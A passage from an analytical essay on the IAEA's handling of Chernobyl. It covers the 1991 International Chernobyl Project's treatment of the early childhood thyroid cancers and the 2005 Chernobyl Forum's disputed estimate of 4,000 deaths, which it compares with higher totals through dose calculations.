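Neither explanation accounts for the five years between the Soviet admission about the rods and the Agency's correction. Diplomacy probably mattered here, because the IAEA needed Moscow's goodwill to learn anything more about Soviet reactors. *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix, Director-General of the IAEA* (Henderson, 1986) records that in November 1986 Blix told a British minister, Timothy Renton, that Soviet cooperation had been essential to the Agency's safety review. INSAG-7 appeared eleven months after the Soviet Union dissolved, when criticising its nuclear industry carried much less risk. But INSAG also relied on the two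 later Soviet investigations, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive. Many years later Blix told the Kyiv Security Forum that the Russians had tried to "downplay this a little", referring to the combination of operator errors and design flaws.

The historian Kate Brown's *Classified! The secret radiation files* quotes Blix warning the Board a few weeks after the explosion that, if there were another accident, "the general public will no longer believe" that the risk was almost negligible. This is good evidence that the Agency worried about public confidence in the industry, but weak evidence of distortion, because the same worry is a reason to make reactors safer. A 1986 article in the Agency's Bulletin, apparently by someone in the industry, called public perception the industry's biggest task and communication "almost more important than technical improvement" (IAEA).

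Blaming the operators mainly suited the Soviet government, which had more than a dozen other RBMKs to keep running. A wish to protect nuclear power does not explain the error about the cause very well. Western companies had good reason to want the RBMK's faults exposed, because their own reactors did not share them, whereas operator error could happen at any reactor. Pierre Tanguy, head of nuclear safety at the French utility EDF, was already saying at the Vienna meeting that the lessons were specific to the Chernobyl type (*Western experts rule out N-accident*).

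Concern for the industry is a more plausible explanation for how INSAG presented its forecast of deaths, because 0.03 per cent sounds far less alarming than several thousand people. INSAG may also have chosen the percentage because it was wary of a speculative calculation, though it did give a number for the evacuees.

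## The 1991 International Chernobyl Project

The IAEA's first large study of the people living with Chernobyl's fallout began with a Soviet request in October 1989. The Soviet government asked the Agency to bring in foreign experts to assess the government's plan for letting people live safely in contaminated areas and how well it had protected their health so far. About 825,000 people then lived in the affected parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, according to the IAEA's overview of the results, *The International Chernobyl Project* (1991).

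Under Moscow's plan, the government would relocate people only if they would otherwise receive more than 350 mSv from the accident over a 70-year lifetime. L. A. Buldakov, a Soviet radiation specialist, explained this limit at a conference in Vienna in May 1991, and the IAEA printed the discussion. He said that short exposures below 1,000 mSv seemed to produce no noticeable effects, so he and his colleagues divided that number by about three to allow for the greater sensitivity of children. The Belarusian Academy of Sciences had objected to the limit in 1989, so the IAEA was entering a dispute between Moscow and the republics that had received most of the fallout.

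### Who directed the study

Blix told the Vienna conference that the inquiry had needed a "scientific direction separate from the Agency". The IAEA organised the work, while an International Advisory Committee of about 20 scientists approved the plan and took responsibility for the conclusions. The committee's chairman, Itsuzo Shigematsu, ran the foundation in Hiroshima that studies survivors of the atomic bombs. About 200 experts took part as volunteers. The committee wanted to finish within a year.

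Brown gives a less lofty reason for this arrangement. In her account, Abel González, an IAEA official, enlisted other UN bodies because he worried that the Agency's duty to promote nuclear energy would make it look like an interested party. Both reasons could be true. If Brown is right, the Agency saw the problem with its dual mandate and tried to address it.

The separation was incomplete, though, because the IAEA had its own representative on the committee and the Soviet Ministry of Atomic Power and Industry provided most of the logistics.

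### Comparing neighbouring villages

Fred Mettler, an American radiologist, led the health study. In the second half of 1990 his teams examined 1,356 people in seven contaminated settlements and six cleaner ones where people lived in much the same way. In each settlement they chose people by year of birth, about 20 each at ages 2, 5, 10, 40 and 60, so that they could compare people of the same age across settlements.

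Comparing the same villages before and after the accident would have been better, but few medical records survived from before 1986. The design also assumed that the cleaner villages had escaped most of the exposure, which Belarusian scientists doubted. According to Brown, they found surprisingly high levels of radioactive material in corpses from Vitebsk, a relatively clean province, and attributed this to contaminated food moving around the country. If people in the comparison villages had also eaten such food, any difference between the groups would have been harder to detect.

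The Project measured radioactive caesium in the bodies of more than 9,000 people and generally found less than most models predicted. It estimated that residents of the contaminated settlements would receive 80 to 160 mSv over 70 years, compared with official Soviet estimates of 150 to 400 mSv.

Nobody could make the same check for iodine-131, because this radioactive form of iodine loses half its strength every eight days and only about a thousandth remains after 80 days. The thyroid, a gland in the neck, absorbs and concentrates iodine, so a child who drinks contaminated milk can receive a large dose to the thyroid and a small one everywhere else. Soviet scientists had estimated average thyroid doses for children up to the age of seven in seven of the surveyed settlements, ranging from less than 0.2 to 3.2 grays. (The gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs. For this kind of radiation,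 one gray to the thyroid is a dose of one sievert to that organ.) At the top of the range, a child's thyroid had received within weeks at least 20 times the dose that the Project expected from external radiation, caesium and strontium over a lifetime.

### Why the team did not examine liquidators or evacuees

The Project left out the liquidators. Of the more than 100,000 people evacuated from around the plant, it considered only those who had settled in the areas under study. The committee explained that the Project concerned people living in contaminated areas in 1990, and that Soviet medical centres were reportedly monitoring the liquidators. It also thought that finding and examining people who had moved away would have been impossible.

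In *Health Effects* (1996), a defence of the Project in the IAEA's Bulletin, Mettler gave a more practical reason. The residents were still receiving radiation, and the government could reduce their dose by moving them or changing their food. It could do nothing about the dose liquidators had already received.

That is a good reason if the purpose is to decide who should move, but not if it is to find out how much harm the accident did, since the missing groups included many of the people with the highest doses. At the Vienna conference, V. G. Bar'yakhtar, vice-president of Ukraine's Academy of Sciences, put the recorded doses of Ukrainian liquidators at 100 to 200 mSv. Many had received in a short time about as much as the Project expected residents to receive in 70 years. Ukraine had dose figures for 56,000 of its 129,000 liquidators, so a study of some of them looks feasible.

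K. K. Dushutin, who directed a research centre at Chernobyl, told the conference that researchers should concentrate on liquidators, evacuees from the town of Pripyat and children with high thyroid doses. He argued that good health in those groups would reassure everyone else, but good health among ordinary villagers would not show that the people at greatest risk were well.

The Agency acknowledged the omission. Blix mentioned in his opening speech that the Project had not answered questions about the emergency workers or the people who had moved away.

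### What the doctors found

The two groups of villages looked physically similar, but people in the contaminated ones were far more anxious to leave. The figures come from the committee's overview and from Mettler.

| Finding | Contaminated settlements | Comparison settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Adults needing medical care | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Children with thyroid nodules (lumps) | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
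| Adults with thyroid nodules | up to 15% | up to 15% |
| People who thought they had, or might have, an illness caused by radiation | up to 90% | 75% |
| Adults who wanted to move away | 72% | 8% |

The doctors also found no significant differences in thyroid hormones, blood counts or children's growth. They ruled out lead poisoning, which many parents feared because helicopters had dropped lead on the burning reactor. The committee called the stress out of proportion to the contamination, but it took the anxiety seriously and refused to describe worried villagers as irrational.

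Some of these comparisons could have revealed only a very large effect. The teams examined nearly 800 children aged between 2 and 10, so a rate of 0.5 per cent means about four children with nodules across both groups. Thyroid cancer was even harder to detect this way, and a doctor looking for it had to go to the hospitals that treated it. The disease normally affects about one child in a million each year. Even at 30 times that rate, the chance of a new case in a given year among the 400 or so children in the contaminated settlements would have been about 1 per cent.

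González described the Project as "a confirmatory study; it is not an epidemiological study in itself". Others at the conference were less careful about this distinction. A. K. Gus'kova, a leading Soviet radiation doctor, said she was happy to learn that the people concerned had suffered no notable damage in the first five years.

### The reassuring conclusion and the forecast beside it

The committee began its conclusions on health by reporting "no health disorders that could be attributed directly to radiation exposure". In the next paragraph, it wrote that the official data could not exclude an increase in some types of tumour, and that the reported thyroid doses in children might lead to a detectable rise in thyroid tumours in the future. So the committee did not hide the forecast in its technical volume.

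The detailed predictions, however, were in the Technical Report, which ran to more than 500 pages. Mettler thought its length, price and limited availability had kept many people from reading it. In a passage he quotes, the team expected the large release of radioactive iodine to cause extra thyroid cancers "in the decades to come", mostly among people exposed as children.

To illustrate the possible health effects of the doses, the team imagined a settlement of 10,000 people who each received 0.1 Sv of external radiation over 70 years. It predicted that thyroid cancers would nearly double, leukaemia would rise by about 40 per cent and total cancer deaths would rise by about 3 per cent.

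The last figure follows from the collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, which at 5 per cent per sievert gives about 50 extra deaths. About 2,000 of the 10,000 people would die of cancer anyway, so the increase is 2.5 per cent. A total of 2,000 typically varies by about 45 in either direction by chance alone. The committee was therefore right that an overall increase in cancer would be hard to see, although 50 deaths in one small town would be a serious matter. Thyroid cancer and leukaemia rise by much larger percentages because they are much rarer.

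González wondered whether researchers would ever detect any late effects. He thought the doses around Chernobyl were about 100 times lower than those in the studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a study would need about 10,000 times as many people. The required number grows with the square of the reduction in dose, because extra cases fall in proportion to the dose while chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number studied. Mettler disagreed, saying that thyroid cancers might be "very easy to see" in some groups of children. González's argument does fail for those groups, because the normal rate of thyroid cancer in children is close to zero and their thyroid doses were high.

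J. Nauman, a Polish delegate, proposed adding a sentence to the main conclusion to explain that cancers caused by radiation should not be expected before 1995. Mettler agreed that the team was unlikely to have found such cancers yet. Without the added sentence, readers could easily take the absence of cancer in 1990 as good news, though most specialists would have predicted it even for an accident that later caused thousands of cases.

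Some of the caution did reach the press. Physics Today's *International Team Examines Health in Zones Contaminated by Chernobyl* (1991) said that the report "largely validates" the Soviet assessments, and also that the team could not determine whether there were excess cancers. Its opening summary did not mention the forecast of thyroid tumours.

### Children who were already ill

The committee wrote of leukaemia and thyroid tumours since the accident that "only hearsay information relating to such tumours was available". The chairman of Belarus's Chernobyl committee asked the conference to change this statement. He said doctors had registered 14 cases of thyroid cancer in the Gomel region in 1990, compared with a single case up to 1985. An institute in Minsk had checked the 14 cases, he said, and Moscow had confirmed them.

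N. D. Tron'ko, who directed the Institute of Endocrinology in Kyiv, reported a similar jump. His clinic operated on 20 cases in 1990, after one or two a year between 1985 and 1988. He suggested that better medical care might have brought more cases to light, but he doubted that the first cancers from radiation would take ten years to appear.

Bar'yakhtar's objection is particularly awkward for the Project because he had sat on the Advisory Committee. He called the Project's statement that studies had not substantiated the reported illnesses "too optimistic" and said it was unacceptable in its present form.

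Mettler replied that, at his request, pathologists at his institute had since confirmed 20 cases of thyroid cancer. He still did not know whether radiation had caused them. Doctors had little information about the normal rate, and some had switched from feeling children's necks to scanning them with ultrasound, which finds smaller tumours. He expected to wait another five or ten years for a firm answer.

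By late May 1991, the head of the health study knew that at least 20 children's cancers were more than hearsay. Yet the conclusions that the IAEA sent to its General Conference on 11 July still contained the sentence about hearsay and the one Bar'yakhtar had rejected. They also mentioned a possible "slight increase" in these tumours, where the overview has "an increase".

The committee had approved its conclusions in March, the Board had agreed in June to pass them on, and changing them might have meant recalling scientists from ten countries. That is an innocent explanation for leaving the conclusions unchanged, but it does not explain why the Agency failed to add a one-sentence covering note about the confirmed cases. This omission is the best evidence that the Agency was slow to correct a reassuring statement.

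The Agency did, however, publish the exchange, which it would hardly have done if it had been determined to suppress reports of the cancers. It had not planned to print the conference discussions, but decided they were interesting enough to transcribe from tape. The proceedings include the figures from Gomel and Kyiv, the objections and Mettler's confirmation.

### How scientists came to accept the link

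The news reached a wider audience in September 1992, when V. S. Kazakov and two other Belarusian doctors wrote to Nature. They reported that thyroid cancer cases among the country's children had risen from about four a year in the late 1980s to 55 in 1991. Nature published a supporting letter from the WHO's Keith Baverstock and his colleagues at the same time.

Baverstock and Williams (2006) recall in *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* that many scientists were sceptical. Some proposed causes unconnected with Chernobyl. The sceptics' argument about screening was reasonable, since a disease with few symptoms appears more common when doctors start looking for it. But screening alone could not easily explain why the increase was so large, or why it was concentrated in children from the most contaminated regions.

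*Thyroid cancer in children in Belarus after Chernobyl* (1993) argued that the increases were consistent with radioactive iodine as the cause, and that if so, many more cases would follow. By 1996 the IAEA's Bulletin was printing the same view. A report published beside Mettler's article called it "highly likely" that iodine was responsible and found no other plausible explanation.

A case-control study settled the matter for most researchers in 2005. Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues compared the radiation doses of 276 people in Belarus and Russia who had developed thyroid cancer after childhood exposure with those of 1,300 similar people without the disease. A thyroid dose of one gray multiplied the risk by roughly five to eight.

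The number of cases continued to grow. Among people exposed as children, Baverstock and Williams give about 2,000 cases by 2000 and an estimated 4,000 by 2005. In 2018 UNSCEAR counted 19,233 cases in Belarus, Ukraine and the four most contaminated regions of Russia between 1991 and 2015, among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident.

UNSCEAR attributed about a quarter of the thyroid cancer cases to the accident, or roughly 4,800, with a range from 7 to 50 per cent (1,300 to 9,600 cases). In the early 1990s radiation accounted for almost every childhood case in the worst-affected areas, but those children have since reached ages when thyroid cancer is more common anyway, and doctors have examined them more closely than most people. Very few of the patients have died, although many need surgery and lifelong medication.

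### The case against the IAEA

Baverstock and Williams accuse the Project of failing to follow up the cases that local doctors reported in 1990. They argue that the IAEA's promotional mandate and its links with industry "would not make evidence of carcinogenic risks following a nuclear accident welcome news". They also say that over the next few years, senior IAEA officials were antagonistic to reports of the increase. In their view, the delay held up help for the affected countries.

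Both men knew the subject well, and Baverstock had been right in 1992 when many others were wrong, but he was also a participant in the dispute. The first part of the accusation needs some correction, since Mettler did have 20 cases checked, though after the Project had ended. In the part about the mandate, the two authors infer a motive. They name no official who discouraged an inquiry and quote no document in which anyone at the IAEA gave the industry's reputation as a reason for doubt.

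Brown gives a harsher account, based on archives. She writes that during the examinations, Soviet doctors gave IAEA consultants biopsies from children with thyroid cancer, which was occurring at 20 to 30 times the usual rate. The consultants doubted the diagnoses because the doses seemed too low and the cancers had appeared too soon. Mettler's statement in Vienna supports her claim that the cases existed, and it suggests that he took them seriously enough to ask for a second opinion.

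Her claim that the IAEA designed the study to placate the public is much weaker. She compares the Project with a 1980 letter in which Clarence Lushbaugh, an American doctor, privately recommended studies of nuclear workers as a "counter-measure" to anti-nuclear propaganda. Lushbaugh was writing about American workers, six years before the Chernobyl accident. His letter shows that some people in the field thought this way, but it is not evidence of what Shigematsu's committee intended.

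Reviewers have also challenged Brown's broader argument that low doses from Chernobyl caused widespread illness. Jim Smith, a British environmental scientist who has worked on Chernobyl for decades, objected in the Journal of Radiological Protection that her book *Manual for Survival* left out most of the published research on the accident. That criticism matters for her claims about birth defects, heart disease and damaged immune systems, but it does little to undermine her account of the thyroid biopsies, because later research confirmed that those cancers were real.

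Mettler defended the Project in 1996 by saying it had predicted the problem. The team had warned of future thyroid cancers in children and recommended special medical programmes for those with high doses. It had also endorsed the WHO's idea of following high-risk groups over many years. He complained that several research teams were instead competing to study the same questions. His defence is fair about the forecast, but it does not address the objection that the committee treated cancers already in the hospitals as hearsay.

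### Institutional interest or a common mistake?

Before Chernobyl, most specialists thought iodine-131 carried little risk of cancer. Swedish researchers had followed large numbers of patients who received it to diagnose or treat thyroid disease and found no significant increase in thyroid cancer. But those studies included almost no children. Later analysis of people exposed to X-rays showed that the risk was much higher for those exposed at a young age.

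Baverstock and Williams think this belief probably led the team to discount the reports. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the team also forecast an excess of thyroid cancer from radioactive iodine. The timing of the cancers probably mattered more. Tron'ko told the conference that the known delay before cancers appeared was about ten years in Hiroshima and Nagasaki and eight in the Marshall Islands, where American weapons tests had exposed the inhabitants. A researcher who relied on those examples would expect cancers around Chernobyl from the mid-1990s, and would look for another explanation when they appeared in 1990.

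University scientists who had no duty to promote nuclear power shared these assumptions, and many remained sceptical in 1992. An agency concerned only with safety would probably have recruited the same experts and heard the same doubts.

Some possible motives were also unrelated to the IAEA's mandate. Brown points out that the American government was facing lawsuits from people who had lived downwind of its nuclear tests. Baverstock and Williams report that by 1992 American officials had a reassessment showing that earlier work had underestimated thyroid doses from the Nevada tests, but did not publish it until after a newspaper leak in 1997. The American government therefore had its own reasons to hope that iodine-131 was harmless.

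The shared mistake explains the team's doubts in 1990 better than it explains the Agency's failure to amend its conclusions in 1991. By then the IAEA had the doctors' names, confirmed diagnoses and an objection from a member of its own committee. Concern for the reputation of nuclear power may have made a correction seem less urgent, though nobody has produced a document to prove it. The scientists who published in support of the Belarusian doctors sixteen months after the conference included an official of the WHO's European office, which had no role in promoting nuclear power.

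## The 2005 Chernobyl Forum and the figure of 4,000 deaths

On 5 September 2005 the IAEA, the WHO and the UN Development Programme announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation from Chernobyl. The figure covered only the 600,000 or so people who had received the highest doses, but many newspapers treated it as the toll of the whole accident. The source paper also gave a figure of about 9,000 for a larger population, and seven months later the WHO's cancer agency published an estimate of 16,000 for Europe.

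### Who belonged to the Forum

The announcement presented the work of the Chernobyl Forum. The IAEA set up the Forum in early 2003 with seven other UN bodies, including the WHO, UNSCEAR, UNDP and the World Bank, and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Its task was to agree "authoritative consensual statements" about the accident's effects, according to the proceedings of its closing conference, *Chernobyl: Looking Back to Go Forward* (IAEA, 2008). The Forum's chairman, Burton Bennett, came from the Hiroshima foundation whose former head, Shigematsu, had chaired the 1991 study.

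Two groups of experts from 12 countries reviewed the published research. The IAEA coordinated the group on the environment. The American scientist Lynn Anspaugh chaired it, and Mikhail Balonov, a Soviet-trained radiation expert on the IAEA's staff, was its scientific secretary. The WHO coordinated the group on health. Elisabeth Cardis, of the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), presented that group's findings on cancer, and Fred Mettler, who had led the health study in 1990, presented its findings on other illnesses.

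This arrangement kept the IAEA somewhat separate from the estimate of deaths. The separation was limited because Balonov also belonged to the team that reviewed the cancer findings, but the estimate was older than the Forum, and nobody has shown that he altered it.

The three governments were full members of the Forum. Their scientists worked in both groups, and in April 2005 the Forum approved the two reports as the common position of the eight UN bodies and the three states. The governments also had money at stake. Ukraine had spent 15 per cent of its state budget on the aftermath in 1992 and was still spending about 5 per cent in the years before 2006, according to the foreword to Fairlie and Sumner (2006), *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)*. The Forum advised the three states to stop paying unnecessary benefits to people in less contaminated areas, and these cuts would be easier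 to defend if the expected harm was small.

### The press release, the digest and the WHO report

The press release *Chernobyl: the true scale of the accident* (WHO, IAEA and UNDP, 2005) promised "definitive answers" in its subtitle. Its first sentence attributed the figure of 4,000 deaths to "an international team of more than 100 scientists" but did not specify which people the figure covered. Much further down, the release listed them as emergency workers from 1986 and 1987, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. It gave the total size of these groups, about 600,000 people, later still.

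The figure of 4,000 combined about 50 emergency workers who had already died, nine children who had died of thyroid cancer, and a predicted 3,940 deaths from cancer and leukaemia. The release attributed all of the roughly 50 workers' deaths to acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose. But according to the Forum's own digest, 28 workers died of the syndrome in 1986 and 19 more died of various causes by 2004.

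An editor in the IAEA's public information division prepared the Chernobyl Forum's digest, *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), which summarised the expert reports for a general audience. The digest dismissed claims of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths as "exaggerated" and put the total at around 4,000. The same sentence named the groups it counted, which was an improvement on the press release. But the comparison was unfair, because most of the higher claims covered everyone the fallout had reached, not just those groups.

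The digest also included a finding that the press release left out. In a group of 61,000, Russia's registry of clean-up workers attributed about 230 deaths between 1991 and 1998 to radiation. The release gave a figure of fewer than 50 deaths "directly attributed" to radiation. The word "directly" may have been meant to exclude deaths that can be detected only statistically, but few readers would have guessed that. The Forum later called the registry's findings preliminary.

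According to Fairlie and Sumner, the July 2005 draft of the health experts' report forecast close to 9,000 deaths. Cardis gave a figure of 9,000 to 10,000 at the Forum's conference in Vienna, which opened the day after the press release. When the WHO published the final version, *Health effects of the Chernobyl accident and special health care programmes* (2006), it announced a figure of up to 9,000 excess cancer deaths (UN News, *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*).

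The WHO's later total was 5,000 deaths higher than the Forum's 4,000, but both came from a 1996 conference paper by Cardis and six colleagues, including Anspaugh. Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation* describes it as curious that the press release called the 4,000 figure "new" and credited it to more than 100 scientists. Cardis told the magazine that the paper "was never meant to make the headlines" ten years later. The IAEA had published the 1996 paper itself, so it can hardly be accused of concealing the higher total, but in 2005 it and its partners chose to announce only the lower one.

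In 2006 the Forum revised its digest, *Chernobyl's Legacy*, and withdrew the overall total. The second revised version describes the number of fatal cancers as "impossible to assess reliably, with any precision". It still gives a figure of up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. For the 5 million living in other contaminated areas, it gives only a percentage increase in cancer deaths, of less than 1 per cent.

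As in INSAG's 1986 forecast, the percentage obscures a large number. According to the digest, about 100,000 of the 600,000 people, or one in six, are expected to die of cancer from other causes. At that rate about 830,000 of the 5 million would, and 1 per cent of that is 8,300. An increase of "less than one per cent" could therefore mean more deaths than the 4,000 given in the digest. In the revised text, the description of the high claims also changed from "exaggerated" to "highly exaggerated".

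### How the totals follow from the doses

*The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, an April 2006 briefing by Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, compares the two older predictions with a new one for 40 European countries. The first three columns of figures below, apart from collective dose, come from the briefing. The collective doses and the deaths per person-sievert are calculated from those figures by multiplication and division.

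| People counted | Number | Average dose (mSv) | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Predicted deaths | Deaths per person-sievert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones | 600,000 | 66 | 39,600 | 4,000 | 0.10 |
| The same people plus residents of other contaminated areas | about 6 million | 14 | 84,000 | 9,000 | 0.11 |
| Population of 40 European countries | about 570 million | 0.5 | 285,000 | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) | 0.056 |

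For the first group, 600,000 people multiplied by 0.066 sieverts gives 39,600 person-sieverts. Dividing 4,000 deaths by that number gives 0.10, or one death for every 10 person-sieverts. The second row adds about 5.4 million people whose doses were much smaller, around 0.008 sieverts each. There are so many of them that both the collective dose and the number of deaths more than double.

The average dose across Europe as a whole was very small, at 0.5 mSv, but 570 million people were exposed. About 70 per cent of the European collective dose went to people outside the second group, who are not included in the estimates of either 4,000 or 9,000 deaths.

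Deaths rise more slowly than dose in the last row because Cardis and colleagues used a lower risk per sievert for Europe. The 1996 paper relied mainly on data from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, who received their radiation in an instant. Its coefficient of about 10 per cent per sievert is twice the ICRP's 5 per cent, which has been halved to account for small or slow doses, so the 1996 figure probably includes no such reduction. The European estimate used models from BEIR VII, a US National Academy of Sciences review of low-dose radiation. These models reduce the risk from such doses by about a third. Differences in age and in ordinary cancer rates between populations also affect the result.

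The coefficient of 0.056 is approximate because the average dose is rounded to 0.5 mSv and covers only 1986 to 2005, when people received about 85 per cent of their lifetime dose. Including the rest would lower the coefficient to about 0.048.

Applying one coefficient to all three groups separates the two choices.

| People counted | Deaths at 0.056 per person-sievert | Deaths at 0.10 per person-sievert |
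|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| 6 million | 4,700 | 8,400 |
| 570 million | 16,000 | 28,500 |

Counting the largest group instead of the smallest multiplies the estimated deaths by about seven, while changing the risk coefficient nearly doubles them. The dispute over the Forum's figure was therefore much more about whom to count than about how dangerous a given dose is.

The 600,000 people counted in the press release included only 200,000 liquidators, those who worked in 1986 and 1987, along with evacuees and residents of the most contaminated zones. The total happens to match the number of registered liquidators, but the 400,000 or so who registered later are missing from the calculation. The revised digest gives an average dose of about 100 mSv for all 600,000 liquidators. If the missing workers averaged that much, they would add 40,000 person-sieverts, roughly as much as the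 entire collective dose used to estimate the 4,000 deaths. The real addition is probably smaller, because many of them worked further from the reactor.

### Should anyone count very small doses?

Over the 20 years after the accident, the average European received about 0.5 mSv from Chernobyl and about 20 mSv from natural sources. The estimate of 16,000 deaths depends on the linear no-threshold model holding at doses as small as 0.5 mSv. BEIR VII concluded that it does, and that even the smallest dose could slightly increase a person's risk.

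Richard Garwin, an American physicist who worked for decades on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, defended counting these doses with an analogy. In *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise* (Garwin, 2006), he imagined taking one cent from each of 300 million Americans. Nobody's standard of living would change, but he would have $3 million. If many people did the same, the victims would eventually notice. A nuclear accident may likewise cause thousands of deaths even if the risk to each person is too small to matter to them.

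The analogy with cents holds only if risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, which critics of such calculations dispute. Cells can repair some radiation damage, and nobody has been able to measure whether half a millisievert causes any cancer. If risk falls faster than dose, the true European total could be much closer to the total for the contaminated areas. It could also be higher than the calculation suggests because, as Fairlie and Sumner point out, small doses might do more harm than a straight line predicts. Cardis and colleagues list the unknown effect of very low doses as a further uncertainty in their estimate.

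The predicted deaths amount to about 0.01 per cent of all cancer deaths in the population, so researchers will not be able to settle the question statistically. In a report 25 years after the accident, IARC still found "considerable variability" in assessments of its future consequences.

UNSCEAR has no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it has been even more reluctant than the Forum to estimate a total death toll. In its 2008 review it declined to project deaths among people who received low doses from Chernobyl, because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. The ICRP had advised in 2007 against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses over large populations. So there is a respectable scientific case, independent of the IAEA's mandate, for leaving most of Europe out of the estimate.

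But the press release did not make that case. Garwin complained that the Forum ignored the dose to the rest of the world "without even making the argument" that it was harmless or negligible. UNSCEAR refused to give a number, but the release gave one and presented it as the true scale of the accident. The case against counting trivial doses also does not explain why the release left out 5 million people in contaminated areas. They had received 10 to 20 mSv on average, and the WHO's experts were willing to include them.

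### Estimates above 16,000

Garwin reached a higher figure than Cardis and colleagues using almost the same risk per sievert. He multiplied UNSCEAR's older estimate of 600,000 person-sieverts for the accident as a whole by 0.057, which gives about 34,000 deaths. He supported nuclear power, so hostility to the industry does not explain his objection. He thought its benefits outweighed even the consequences of Chernobyl, and he wanted the industry to admit those consequences and then make that case.

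The TORCH report, by Fairlie and Sumner, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. Rebecca Harms, a German Green member of the European Parliament, had commissioned it as a reply to the Forum. The range corresponds to a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts and a risk of death of 5 to 10 per cent per sievert. Despite its hostile foreword, the report used ordinary methods, and most of the difference from the Forum's figure comes from counting deaths worldwide.

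In April 2006 Greenpeace published a forecast, based on Belarusian cancer statistics, of about 270,000 cancers and 93,000 deaths. The Health Physics Society (2006), an American association of radiation-protection specialists, objected that the report implied the accident had caused every increase in disease after 1986.

Cardis and colleagues found reasons for caution about the same kind of trend. Cancer rates across Europe had been rising before the accident, and better diagnosis and registration seemed to explain most of the steeper rise in contaminated areas. Deaths from other diseases had also increased among adults in Belarus and Ukraine. Greenpeace's total of 93,000 deaths from 600,000 person-sieverts would mean a coefficient of about 0.16 deaths per person-sievert, nearly three times the BEIR VII value. BEIR VII acknowledged that its estimates might be wrong by a factor of two or three,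 so Greenpeace's total is very high but not impossible.

Claims of around a million deaths are much harder to defend. The best known comes from a 2009 book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two Belarusian colleagues, who estimated that the accident had caused 985,000 deaths by 2004. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributed the difference to radiation, without relating the deaths to the doses people had received.

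Reviewers rejected this method because many other things had changed at the same time. Death rates rose sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, even in places with little fallout, as poverty, heavy drinking and heart disease increased. Balonov, one of the harshest reviewers, had his own work for the Forum to defend, but the doses support his objection. If a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts had caused 985,000 deaths, that would mean 1.6 deaths per person-sievert, almost 30 times the BEIR VII value. All of those deaths would also have had to occur within 18 years, before many radiation-induced cancers would have appeared.

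### How the agencies defended the 4,000

Bennett himself seems to have doubted the number. According to Greenpeace's *IAEA deliberately downplays Chernobyl death toll to pave way for nuclear renaissance* (2005), he told questioners at the Vienna conference that the 4,000 was "up in the air" and a very rough estimate. Greenpeace is hostile to the IAEA, and it wrongly claims in the same statement that the IAEA had counted only clean-up workers. But the remark is consistent with the warning in the revised digest that small changes in the assumptions could greatly change the prediction.

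According to the press release, up to 4,000 people could die. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, was less careful in a speech that a deputy read to the conference. He included the figure among the Forum's "definitive numbers" and stated that a total of 4,000 deaths "will eventually be attributable" to the accident.

In the press release, Balonov compared the figure of 4,000 deaths with estimates Soviet scientists made in 1986. But the Soviet dose figures from that year implied about six times as many deaths, and even INSAG's lower forecast of about 5,000 covered 75 million people. If Balonov meant these figures, the comparison was misleading.

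By the following spring, the agencies were explaining their use of the 4,000 figure. In *Chernobyl's death toll*, the journalist Rob Edwards quotes an IAEA spokeswoman who called it "a bold action to put out a new figure" far below conventional wisdom. The Agency argued that it had highlighted the figure to counter much higher claims. Zhanat Carr, a WHO radiation scientist who had worked on the Forum's environment report, told New Scientist that the press release and the report behind it had been a "political communication tool", and that this might not be the best approach scientifically.

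The agencies had a decent reason to reassure people. The Forum found that anxiety, depression and a sense of helplessness were the accident's largest public health problem. Some residents had become so fatalistic that they drank heavily or ate mushrooms and game from contaminated forests. Exaggerated death tolls probably made these problems worse, and correcting them was a proper task for a health agency. However, the agencies could also have reassured villagers with the figure of 9,000 deaths, since it still meant an increase of less than 1 per cent in their cancer deaths.

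### Could the IAEA's mandate have influenced the figure?

The IAEA's mandate probably did not shape the calculation. Cardis worked for the WHO's cancer agency, and her team had made the prediction nine years earlier. They used a higher risk per sievert than BEIR VII would later support, whereas an author who wanted to protect the industry would probably have chosen a lower one. The prediction was reasonable for the people it covered, but it left out the later liquidators.

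The announcement, however, required someone to choose between two totals from the same paper. The IAEA's public information staff edited the digest and helped to run the press campaign. In his speech about the "definitive numbers", ElBaradei also said that Chernobyl had damaged the nuclear industry and that repairing the industry's reputation had taken nearly two decades of safe operation. The industry soon used the announcement. In a guide for journalists, the industry's news agency, NucNet (2006), contrasted the "fewer than 50 deaths" with early speculation about tens of thousands.

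None of this proves that the IAEA made the choice. Edwards suspected that it did, on the grounds that it was the more powerful agency, but he admitted that nobody outside the IAEA and the WHO knew what had happened between them. The UN's reissue of the press release names the WHO and UNDP as joint issuers, and neither has a duty to promote nuclear energy. In it, a WHO official, Michael Repacholi, summed up the Forum's findings as "a reassuring message". The three governments also had their own reasons to prefer a low number.

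The agencies' later behaviour is some evidence that they differed. At the Vienna conference, the head of the WHO's European office warned against giving the impression that the health consequences had been "mild or acceptable". In April 2006 the WHO included the 9,000 figure in its own announcement and accepted that cancers would occur elsewhere in Europe, though it would not estimate how many.

The IAEA was slower to drop the old total. An article it published after Greenpeace's report still described the Forum as estimating "a total 4000 deaths", even though the revised digest had abandoned that claim. In the article, IAEA experts accused Greenpeace and others of trying to get accurate results from unsound science, and Balonov recalled that liquidators had worked without dosimeters and that Soviet record-keeping was poor. Both problems are good reasons to doubt any precise death toll, including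 the IAEA's.

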